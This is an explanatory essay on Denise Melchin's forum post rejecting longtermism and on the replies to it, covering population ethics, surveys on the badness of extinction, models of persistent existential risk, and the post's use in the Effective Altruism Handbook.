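# Denise Melchin's "Why I am probably not a longtermist" and the replies to it

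## What the post says and the view it questions

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. They compare causes starting from the ideas that helping others matters, that people count equally, and that helping more is better than helping less. Some pay for malaria nets and other cheap health measures in poor countries, some work on the suffering of farmed animals, and many worry about catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation. Longtermism is the main philosophical case for putting those catastrophes first.

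Denise Melchin, a member of the effective altruism movement, published *Why I am probably not a longtermist* on the movement's main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, on 23 September 2021. The short essay explains why she did not find longtermism convincing.

### The argument for longtermism

Longtermism is now usually defined as the view that making the long-run future go better is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill settled on this definition in November 2021, in an edit to his forum post *‘Longtermism’*, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use almost the same words in *Essays on Longtermism*. MacAskill made the edit two months after Melchin's post, so the word's meaning was not quite fixed when she wrote.

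The standard argument has three premises:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
2. There could be vastly many of them.
3. People alive now can predictably affect how those future lives go, or whether anyone gets to live them.

If all three hold, improving the long-run future looks like a key moral priority.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend the first premise with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years' time and saving two people from torture in a hundred years' time. If all else is equal, saving the two seems clearly right. It can make sense to discount future money, because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound does less for the rich, but that reason doesn't apply to pain. Discounting suffering itself at even 3% a year would mean treating an injury today as about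 2.6 million times as bad as the same injury five hundred years from now.

They support the second premise with an estimate intended to be cautious. They assume that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 10^17 people would live in that time. Multiplying that number by the 0.1% chance gives an expected 10^14, or 100 trillion, future people, which is over 10,000 times the number alive today. Settling other solar systems would make the figure far higher.

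The third premise is the one most people balk at, and Greaves and colleagues grant that nobody can foresee the long-run value of many actions, but they think there are a few exceptions. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Human extinction is one such hole, so making it less likely changes the far future in a predictable direction. They cite a 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve this century's risk of an extinction-level strike, from one in a million to one in two million. One two-millionth of 100 trillion lives is 50 million, so the system would cost $400 per life.

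The $400 figure counts everyone who gets to exist because the asteroid missed as a life saved. This assumes that adding a person to the world is about as beneficial as rescuing someone, which none of the three premises states. Melchin spends much of her post questioning that assumption.

MacAskill's definition leaves room for other priorities. He reserves the term "strong longtermism" for the view that the long-run future is *the* key moral priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which he wrote with Hilary Greaves, separates a claim about value from a claim about duty. The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. The claim about duty is that what people ought to do depends mainly on far-future effects.

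People go that far because of the gap in scale. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could cut the chance of a catastrophic outcome from artificial intelligence by 0.001%. A £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the same sum spent on the best health programmes would save roughly four. The 0.001% is a guess, but even if it were two thousand times too high, the AI donation would still do more good. A critic therefore has a better chance of weakening the argument by objecting to one of its premises than by disputing that figure.

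Melchin does not say whether she rejects strong longtermism or the weaker version. The distinction matters because she also writes that she cares very much about passing on the world in a good state. One commenter suggested that someone with concerns like hers might be a longtermist in the weaker sense but not the strong one.

The debate also involves three kinds of catastrophic risk. An extinction risk is a risk that every human being dies. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. One reader under Melchin's post illustrated s-risk with an AI that keeps humanity in an intergalactic torture chamber. Another replied that the term is much broader and covers a sufficiently enormous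 future in which suffering is sparse but never absent. So a civilisation could survive, spread and prosper on average and still contain suffering on an astronomical scale.

Melchin avoids the term "existential risk" when she discusses what people can influence, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition also counts the failure to reach a transhumanist future, in which technology has remade human beings. She considers that failure irrelevant. She instead uses "lock-in" to mean any state that humanity can never escape.

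### Melchin's cruxes

In her summary, Melchin says she is much more interested in making the future good than in making it long or big, because she doesn't think the world is great now and isn't convinced that it will be. She is unsure whether there are any scenarios we could avoid in the near future that would lock the world into a state at least as bad as today's. If there are none, she prefers "traditional neartermist" ways of improving the world, which aim at effects over the next years or decades, as global health charities do.

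The post concerns a worldview, and she says it is not a position on how to rank causes. Someone can reject longtermism and still work on pandemics or AI, since either might kill a great many people alive today. She kept to this distinction in a later comment, where she collected links arguing for reducing existential risk on empirical rather than philosophical grounds and said she "could not be more supportive" of that approach.

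She also had not thoroughly investigated most of her cruxes (beliefs that would change her conclusion if they changed), hence the "probably" in the title. She did not know enough about the probabilities of lock-in to judge it, and she conceded that a reader might think it premature to draw any conclusion before she knew more. If bad lock-ins turned out to warrant the attention, she could imagine describing her worldview as longtermist "when pushed", so her verdict depends on a question she had not yet looked into.

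The rest of the post discusses the cruxes one at a time, under headings on the quality of the future, its length, and people's ability to influence it. A passage titled "What would convince me otherwise" follows each crux.

| Her doubt | What it attacks | What she thinks could move her |
|---|---|---|
| Much of utilitarianism is uncompelling; creating happy people matters far less than sparing people misery | The unstated assumption that adding good lives is a great benefit | Learning that a wide variety of groups want a larger humanity, or that those who suffer most would put the far future first; a good case for moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) together with utilitarianism; everyone living as well as she does |
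| Humanity is not "inherently super awesome" | The same assumption and, in part, premise 1 | Information campaigns with large effects on how people behave; signs that people elsewhere take their moral duties more seriously |
| The future may be no better than today | The assumption that future lives will be good | A better grasp of how people's worldviews lead them to see the world as improving or not |
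| The future may not be very long | Premise 2 | Solid arguments that humanity can reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low |
| Nobody can reliably do good much more than a century ahead, lock-ins aside | Premise 3 | Deliberate effects that lasted more than a few hundred years; bad lock-ins on the horizon that people could avoid or shape |

Melchin's doubts about length and influence directly challenge the argument. She estimates that we can reliably influence the future for the better up to 100 years out, "maybe within a factor of 3". Greaves and colleagues are willing to count everything after a hundred years as the far future, and they claim that the moral value of an action depends mostly on its effects in that period. If Melchin is right, strong longtermists have very little to recommend outside the special case of lock-in.

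Her doubts about quality are harder to match to a premise. She accepts the core of premise 1, since she cares about people's wellbeing "regardless of when it happens". So even a good defence of equal concern for future people doesn't answer her main reasons. But in the passage on humanity's moral record, she says she would give full weight to helping people at any date only if future people are as morally deserving as people are today. That would give people less weight if they behave badly, whatever century they live in. It's an unusual position, and she doesn't develop it.

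Melchin's doubts about the quality of the future mostly challenge the assumption that a longer or larger future would be a gain. A longtermist can give up that assumption and keep the three premises, and several commenters argued that a bad future is also worth changing.

Melchin's passages on what would change her mind are more useful on some points than on others. A historian could look for deliberate effects that lasted for centuries, and commenters offered possible examples. But she admits that she finds it hard to think of plausible evidence against her low opinion of humanity, since it would have to contradict the world she observes.

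### Reception and use in the Handbook

By January 2026 the post had 257 points from readers' votes and 49 comments. It was first among the posts on the EA Forum's *Criticism of longtermism and existential risk studies* page. It probably reached more people through teaching, though.

In August 2022, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement, released a fourth edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, the reading list for introductory courses. Dalton, Rothman and CEA Groups Team (2022) estimated in *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!* that the contents were very roughly 50% core principles, 30% longtermism and existential risk, 10% animal welfare and 10% global health.

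The fifth section, *What could the future hold?*, has three readings under the heading "The case for and against longtermism": the first chapter of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, a piece about finding longtermism hard and staying motivated anyway, and Melchin's post. Hers is the only one whose title rejects the view. The optional list, *More to explore on ‘What could the future hold?’*, has other criticisms, including Ben Chugg's response to Greaves and MacAskill, but a newcomer who reads only the core readings meets the case against longtermism mainly through her post. *Request for public input*, a later notice about revising the Handbook, gives a best guess that the Handbook has thousands of users a year.

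Melchin was uncomfortable with this. In a comment on the new edition on 1 September 2022, she wrote that a small selfish part of her was happy, but a much bigger part wished that someone had written "something much more substantial". She was "a bit appalled" that her post seemed to be the best critical perspective the movement could offer newcomers. Max Dalton, who worked on the new edition, more or less agreed the next day. He thought the post was good, but after asking around he had concluded that there was not enough high-quality criticism of longtermism from inside effective altruism.

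She replied on 3 September that she had only meant to explore her personal disagreements briefly. She thought a strong case against longtermism would argue from several value systems, engage with the evidence about which causes do the most good, and be "a lot more thorough than I was". This fairly describes what the post lacks. It takes about eight minutes to read and relies on almost no research, and refuting it would refute only one person's reasons.

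The post also affected Melchin's own work. In 2022 she applied, on a whim, to an explicitly longtermist organisation, which turned her down straight away because she did not accept longtermism. She described this in January 2023 in a comment on *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a forum post urging people in the movement to voice criticism even when they fear that funders will punish them. She called the exchange with the organisation kind and professional, said the decision was perfectly fine by her, and hoped it would go on telling applicants its reasons. She used to think fears of being punished for criticism were exaggerated, and put them down to social anxiety. It occurred to her only some time after the rejection that the people who had these fears were "more correct than I previously thought".

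One rejection is weak evidence about a movement, and an organisation with a longtermist mission has an ordinary reason to prefer staff who believe in it. The rejection also did not do Melchin serious harm. In her public comments, which the Forum gathers as *All of D_M_x's Comments + Replies*, she writes that she found few jobs inside effective altruism enticing and that she can still have a major impact through donations. She still thinks it harmful to keep disagreements quiet, but now sees greater personal downsides to voicing them, especially for people who depend on the movement for grants or a salary.

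## Making the future good rather than long or big

Melchin wants the future to be good "as opposed to long or big". Most longtermists want it to be good too, but many also think a good future gets better as more people live in it. Whether they are right is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

### Creating happy people and preventing misery

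Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, counting happiness as positive and suffering as negative. Creating a person with a happy life raises the sum, so it makes the world better. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because of all the people who would never get to live. A well-known objection is that the view implies a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of perfectly happy people, because its sum is bigger. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

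Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. People who never exist cannot miss anything, so on most versions it is no loss to leave them uncreated. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973, when he wrote that he favoured making people happy but was "neutral about making happy people".

But the same reasoning seems to make it neutral to create someone who will live in agony. Hardly anyone accepts that, so many philosophers who like Narveson's slogan adopt the asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to reach this view, by holding that being born can leave a person worse off than never existing but never better off.

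A commenter on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* raised a puzzle for anyone who sees no value in new happy lives. If a mediocre life is exactly as valuable as no life, and a flourishing life is better than a mediocre one, then a flourishing life is better than no life. To reject this conclusion, one has to deny that "better than" is transitive, deny that existing and not existing can be compared, or hold that even the best life is no better than no life.

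Melchin grants that creating happy people is valuable, but finds it "much less valuable" than keeping people out of misery. In a later reply she said, more mildly, that she gives it "a bit less" priority than the longtermists around her do. Both statements can be true if those longtermists also give misery a lot of extra weight. But she never puts a number on the difference in value, and a good deal depends on how large it is.

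In an illustration with figures that are not Melchin's, 95 of 100 future lives are happy and worth +1 each, and 5 are miserable and worth -1 each. A total utilitarian gets 95 - 5 = +90. If creating happiness has a weight of 0.01, the total is 0.95 - 5 = -4.05, which is worse than having no population. At a weight of 0.1, it is 9.5 - 5 = +4.5. The total is zero at a weight of about 0.053, where preventing one miserable life counts as much as creating 19 happy ones.

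The forum essay *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes the rate at which a person would trade bad things against good, which is a matter of values, from the ratio of bad to good they expect in the future, which is a prediction. Melchin is on the pessimistic side on both.

A small weight does not make the far future unimportant, though. If the proportions stay the same but the 100 lives become 10^16, which Bostrom has called a conservative estimate of humanity's potential, the sum is +4.5 × 10^14 at a weight of 0.1 and -4.05 × 10^14 at 0.01. Leaving aside the deaths of people alive at the time, extinction would be an astronomical loss at the first weight and would prevent astronomical net harm at the second. It would be a minor matter only if the weight were very close to the tipping point.

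Smaller longtermist advantages are easier to cancel. In Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's asteroid example, deflection cost $400 per life. If adding a happy life counts for a hundredth of saving one, that rises to $40,000, much worse than the best health charities. But in their AI safety example, a £10,000 donation did as much good as saving 10,000 lives. With the same discount, it would do as much as saving 100, compared with roughly four for health programmes. To make the far future unimportant through her values alone, Melchin would have to cap how much good extra people can add, or give them no weight at all. Even then, future misery would grow with the size of the future, and she counts that in full.

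### What other people value

Melchin said she would give much more priority to making humanity larger if most people in the world turned out to care about it. In response, commenters argued over a survey.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment from Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said which gap was bigger. Someone who thinks mainly of the deaths will pick the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying, while someone who thinks mainly of the lost future will pick the gap between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers count the second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They asked some participants the plain question and gave others variations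 of it.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| The catastrophe sterilises people and kills nobody | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Humanity, if it survives, reaches a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.*

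One commenter cited the low figures for the plain question as evidence that people mind the deaths and not the missing generations. Another replied that the figures rise a lot once people reflect. The first commenter answered that the utopia version describes a world without war, crime or depression, which is a lot to assume, and that the bare reminder persuaded only half the British participants and fewer than 40% of the Americans. No participants were asked to consider a future worse than the present.

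The results fit Melchin's position fairly well. She wrote that if everyone had as good a life as hers, she would be happy to work on making the future big and long. Most participants likewise judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the researchers told them the future would be very good. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that the average respondent thought the future would be about as good as the present, and that those who expected better also judged extinction to be worse. People who already worked on or cared most about existential risk were an exception, since 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad even when told nothing about how good the future would be.

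Caviola and colleagues tested more directly how much weight people give to happiness. They asked Americans to imagine a world where some people feel as if they are falling in love and the rest feel as if they are being tortured. On average, participants wanted about 75% of people to be happy before they thought it better for the world to exist. Torture may be more intense than love, so another experiment specified that the feelings were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average dropped to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

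These shares can be converted into the weights used above, because a weight of *w* on happiness requires a happy share of 1/(1 + *w*) to break even. An answer of 75% implies a weight of about 0.33, and 62% implies about 0.6. A weight of 0.01 would require 99%, so most people seem much less severe than the harsher version of the illustration. But in a pilot study, the same team asked how many happy people a new world would need, alongside 10 who suffer, before respondents would press a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, which implies a weight of 0.01, so the wording of the question changes the implied weight by a factor of thirty or more. The difference may arise because pressing a button makes someone responsible for the suffering.

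These experiments gave the asymmetry little support. Participants thought adding one very happy person to a world of people with neutral lives was about as good as adding one very unhappy person was bad. Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the result in The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in it because he expects such judgments to depend on which populations people are choosing between.

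Participants' preferences also conflicted with total utilitarianism when populations were large. Caviola and colleagues asked them to choose between two blissful civilisations, one of 1 billion people and one of 10 billion, both lasting millions of years with no shortage of resources. Participants slightly preferred the smaller. The median ideal size was 1.5 million. So ordinary opinion seems to be that happy people are worth creating up to a point, which is closer to Melchin's indifference to spreading across the stars than to the total view.

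In the newest survey of attitudes to extinction, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (February 2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues questioned people in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% in each sample said that extinction within a century would be bad. Asked about it in isolation, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

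The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said the chance would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to deserve top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. A longtermist who multiplies probabilities by trillions of lives would set a far lower threshold. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a short course in this kind of multiplication, and it did not change their priorities. The researchers admit that they did not look closely at whether people gave priority to those already alive, which would be Melchin's explanation.

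Surveys also suggest that reducing suffering is a popular long-run goal. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, cites a 2017 poll that asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for. "Minimizing suffering" was the most popular answer, ranked first by roughly a third of respondents.

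Melchin wants to know what values people from many different groups would hold on reflection, without giving larger groups more say, and with extra weight for those who suffer most. Online panels of Britons, Americans and a few Chinese respondents are a poor substitute for this, but they at least count against the idea that the public already shares the longtermist's sense of loss.

### Humanity's moral record and the direction of progress

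Melchin is also unenthusiastic about more people because of how people behave. Few people who hear about the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, give them a significant part of their income. People take intercontinental holidays despite knowing about climate change, and eat meat after hearing about factory farms. She acknowledges that any one person may lack information, disagree about the facts or be doing good in another way. But many have plenty of resources to do better, and she doesn't accept laziness as an excuse. Better incentives might improve their behaviour, though she is "unenthusiastic about a humanity which requires these to behave well".

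Some commenters defended humanity. One argued that nobody can attend to more than a handful of things at once, and that the institutions people build to cope have blind spots. Another asked what Melchin was comparing humanity with, given how cruel nature is and how much learning it takes to be kind. These replies address how much to blame people, which is only part of her complaint. The harm people do, including to factory-farmed animals, is already counted in the sum of wellbeing. Melchin also claims that whether people are good matters in itself, but she gives little argument for this.

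She also writes that if humans were so great, the risks to the future "would solve themselves". That doesn't seem to follow, because decent people can fail to notice a danger or to agree on who should pay to prevent it. A low opinion of humanity can also be a reason to try to improve it. One commenter thought that someone with her view should find changing people's values promising. She partly agrees, since she would be more comfortable with longtermism if its supporters worked harder on producing morally better people by social or medical means.

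Her doubt about progress is more careful. She accepts that extreme poverty and slavery have declined and that people live longer, and she expects these trends to continue. But she suspects that calling the world better overall depends on unusual values. She uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments draw on several separate concerns. Most of the celebrated improvements fall under one of these, care and harm. Someone who cares about loyalty or sanctity may see decline, such as the loss of religion, and someone who gives farmed animals great weight may see no improvement.

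Some longtermists agree with parts of this. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, describes how today's world looks from various moral standpoints. Most religious views imply that most people follow the wrong faith or none, conservatives see marriage collapsing, and environmentalists see ecosystems destroyed. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. But they also say that a deeply flawed world need not be getting worse, or be worse than extinction.

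Melchin also worries that good trends overshoot. She thinks more hedonism and individualism did the world good, but that both are now at or near the point of doing harm. She gives the pursuit of profit as the clearest case of optimising too narrowly. She offers no measurements, and her examples show that a good trend may not stay good, but not that it will turn bad.

One commenter noted that her conclusion doesn't follow from this doubt alone, because a future no better than today could still be extremely good if today is good. In the illustration above, a total utilitarian gets +90 for every hundred lives even without progress. The lack of progress counts against a bigger future only if the present is bad on balance, or if happy lives get very little weight, so this doubt depends heavily on her view about creating happy people.

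Others used the moral foundations to argue against her, saying that loyalty and sanctity also give people reasons to dread extinction, because it would betray their ancestors' efforts and end every tradition. One reader called the conservative's fear that many values will be lost by default "a pretty longtermist concern".

### Whether a bad future is still worth changing

Several commenters said Melchin had argued against only one kind of longtermism, the kind that aims to keep humanity alive. One noted that the case does not rest on total utilitarianism, because many moral theories support it. Another listed values besides happiness that would go unfulfilled if humanity died out, including freedom, love, art and discovery.

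This drew the good objection that most of these things matter only if people exist, so it would be silly to create people in order to have more autonomy in the world. The commenter dropped the autonomy example and made a weaker claim, that a significant fraction of non-utilitarian views would count extinction as very bad, especially if the future looks fairly promising. That is a reason to want humanity to continue but hardly a reason to want it to be enormous, since one planet with love and art seems to be enough.

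The reply about suffering is harder for Melchin to avoid. She cares about people's wellbeing whenever they live, and she thinks misery matters most, so if the future may be terrible, she has a strong reason to reduce s-risks. She worried that only a somewhat totalitarian society could last, and a commenter answered that this makes it "really important to fight totalitarianism in particular". People who focus on suffering can be longtermists without thinking the future will be good. Melchin promised to answer the point about s-risks elsewhere. Her values seem to commit her to reducing s-risks, so if she still isn't a longtermist here, it must be because she doubts what anyone can do.

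A related reply is about variance, meaning how widely the possible futures differ. Suppose, again as an illustration, that two futures are equally likely, one worth +1,000 and the other worth -1,000. The average is zero, but moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one adds 20. If both futures were worth +10, the average would be higher, but moving probability between them would add nothing. So Melchin can't conclude that the future is not worth working on just because it will be mediocre on average. She would also need to show either that the likely futures are much alike or that nobody can shift the odds, and her essay argues only for the latter.

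### MacAskill's "Better Futures"

In 2025 MacAskill published *Better Futures*, a series of essays that seems at first to support Melchin's view. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* argues that future-minded altruists have focused too much on survival and too little on how good the future is if humanity survives.

MacAskill estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a percentage of the best feasible future. He supposes that surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10%, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times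 as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending the risk to survival.

The arithmetic is right, but the 36 depends on the inputs. With survival at 99% and flourishing at 1%, the ratio is 9,801. With both at 10%, it is 1. MacAskill says in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. The ratio also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. He thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. A reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that he understates his own argument. If the future's value is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10^-20 of a near-best one, and flourishing would matter astronomically more. This could equally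 be a reason to distrust the model.

MacAskill and Melchin both put quality first, but MacAskill's idea of quality includes much of the size that Melchin doesn't care about. He measures the future against the best that humanity could achieve. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with almost no animal suffering, and argues that it might still miss nearly everything of value. One reason is its size. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible.

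Melchin compares the future with today. She has no interest in preventing a world where people watch Netflix all day, which she would find "pretty disappointing" but better than one where people routinely starve. MacAskill would count it as a huge loss. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future scoring close to zero on MacAskill's scale could still contain real joy and be wildly better than the present.

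MacAskill argues against this sort of contentment by pointing out that medieval peasants would have taken today's rich countries for Cockaigne, their mythical land of plenty, yet these countries are far from perfect. Melchin could answer that their most obvious flaw is misery, including that of farmed animals, rather than a lack of joys that nobody has yet imagined.

They are closer on misery itself. In a footnote to Forethought's introductory essay, MacAskill estimates that bad things should count 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. In the illustration of 100 lives, that gives happiness a weight of 0.1 to 0.25 and produces a total between +4.5 and +18.75. He can therefore still welcome a population that someone with a weight of 0.01 would rather not create.

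Giving extra weight to misery also makes it harder to be relaxed about a very large future. Forethought considers views on which there is a limit to how much value good things can add, and such a limit would explain why a modest utopia seems good enough. If such a view counts bad things separately from good ones, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars can lose more than half its potential value because one part in 10^22 of it is bad. Melchin need not accept such a strict view. But if 10^16 people spend their lives watching Netflix and one in a thousand is miserable, there are ten trillion miserable lives, which is much worse than disappointing by her own values.

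## Whether humanity can expect a very long future

Figures like 10^16 future people depend on humanity lasting for an extremely long time, and Melchin doubts that it will. People working on existential risk had spent years persuading her that the risk is high. Longtermists then asked her to care about a future that exists only if the risk goes away, which gave her "a sense of whiplash". In a comment under *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, she wrote that she shares the concern about extinction but considers it "an argument against longtermism, not in favour of it".

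One reader saw no conflict between longtermism and the belief that existential risk is high today, because the value of reaching a great future doesn't depend on the odds of reaching it, and the greater that value, the more reason there is to improve the odds. This argument works for a danger that humanity faces only once. But if a similar danger returns every century, escaping this one mostly gives humanity time until the next. So a longtermist who thinks the risk is high today also has to expect humanity to reach existential security, a state in which the risk stays low.

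The philosopher Toby Ord holds both beliefs. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but gives humanity an even chance of avoiding every such catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. His estimates imply that if humanity gets through this century, it has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe after that. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Ord's estimates are consistent, but they depend on the risk falling, and Melchin asked for "solid arguments" for expecting that.

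Melchin worried that a very long future would require "at least soft totalitarianism". A commenter replied that automation might allow narrow, decentralised surveillance that stops catastrophes without leaving room for abuse. Melchin conceded that totalitarianism was not central to her view and that she shouldn't have opened the passage with it. She thinks security is hard to achieve even with totalitarianism, because the world would have to stay totalitarian permanently.

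### What constant risk does to the value of the future

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives a formal version of this worry, building on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

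v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999*v*.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving a 20% risk does as much good as halving a 2% risk, because the larger reduction in risk is offset by a shorter expected future. Even removing this century's risk entirely (*f* = 1) gains only *v*, one century's worth of value.

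More generous assumptions increase the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5*v*. If value doesn't grow but the risk is cut by a tenth in every century from now on, the gain is five-ninths of *v*.

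A century of human life is still a lot, so whether these gains are small depends on the cost. In Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's AI example, spending £1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001%, and a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives. With a constant 20% risk and their ten billion people per century, survival gives humanity an expected five more centuries, or 50 billion lives. The £1 billion is then equivalent to saving 500,000 lives, and the donation to saving five, barely more than through the best health programmes. So if Melchin is right that the risk is high and will stay high, nearly all of the longtermist's advantage disappears, even for a total utilitarian.

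Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this problem is the time of perils hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which gains 20*v*, or 200 times as much as under constant risk. The £10,000 donation is then again worth 1,000 lives.

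The hypothesis has to hold in a demanding form, though. The danger must pass quickly, and the later risk must be very low.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

*Gain from cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, if the risk stays at 20% until the danger passes.*

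A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), has a helpful analogy. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if they survive, should invest heavily in surviving. If they faced the same odds every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

### Whether the danger will pass

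Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a short time of perils (greater wisdom, economic growth and space settlement) and finds none convincing. He finds the idea that humanity might become wiser vague, and doubts that even political unity would be enough. Some countries already contain a twentieth of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many citizens to protect as they do. Humanity might also become richer and spend more on safety, because it would have less to gain from extra consumption and more to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this eventually drives risk towards zero. But the model assumes that risk comes from consumption, when the largest risks seem to come from new technology, and that societies spend optimally on safety, when each country would rather let others pay.

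These objections leave the hypothesis unproven, but they do not show that risk will stay high. In a footnote, the paper also sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, because the topic is too big for one paper. This is a large gap, since several of the replies base their arguments on AI.

One of these replies distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does. For example, there is some chance of nuclear war every year that countries have nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from a change that humanity goes through once, such as building the first AI systems far more capable than people. A commenter under Melchin's post classed both AI and engineered pandemics as transition risks, arguing that the coordination problems are so hard that, once solved, they stay solved. The commenter put the chance of an extremely long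 future at far more than 10% if humanity survives the time of perils.

This is more plausible for AI than for pandemics. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go away, so defences against it have to keep working. The commenter's answer depends partly on digital minds, which can't catch diseases. Melchin later linked to a blog post by Carl Shulman on how catastrophic pandemics could remain a solved problem, so she seems to have found this argument worth pursuing.

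Matthew Rendall, who researches obligations between generations, objects to treating the risk as constant at all. *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) uses the example of a 0.1% annual risk, taken from an official British review of climate economics. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which Rendall finds much too low. A constant rate would be appropriate only if people were sure it was fixed. He thinks there is a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over every competitor. Asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, he said it was just his subjective judgment.

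That is weak support for the number, but the number doesn't have to be large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 2.1*v*, roughly twenty times as much as under constant risk, and the £10,000 donation does as much good as saving about 100 lives. If the chance of the fall is only 1%, the donation still does as much good as saving 15 lives. Melchin would have to be almost certain that existential security is out of reach for this doubt alone to cancel the longtermist's advantage, and she gives no argument strong enough for that. Her lower weight on creating happy lives would reduce these figures further.

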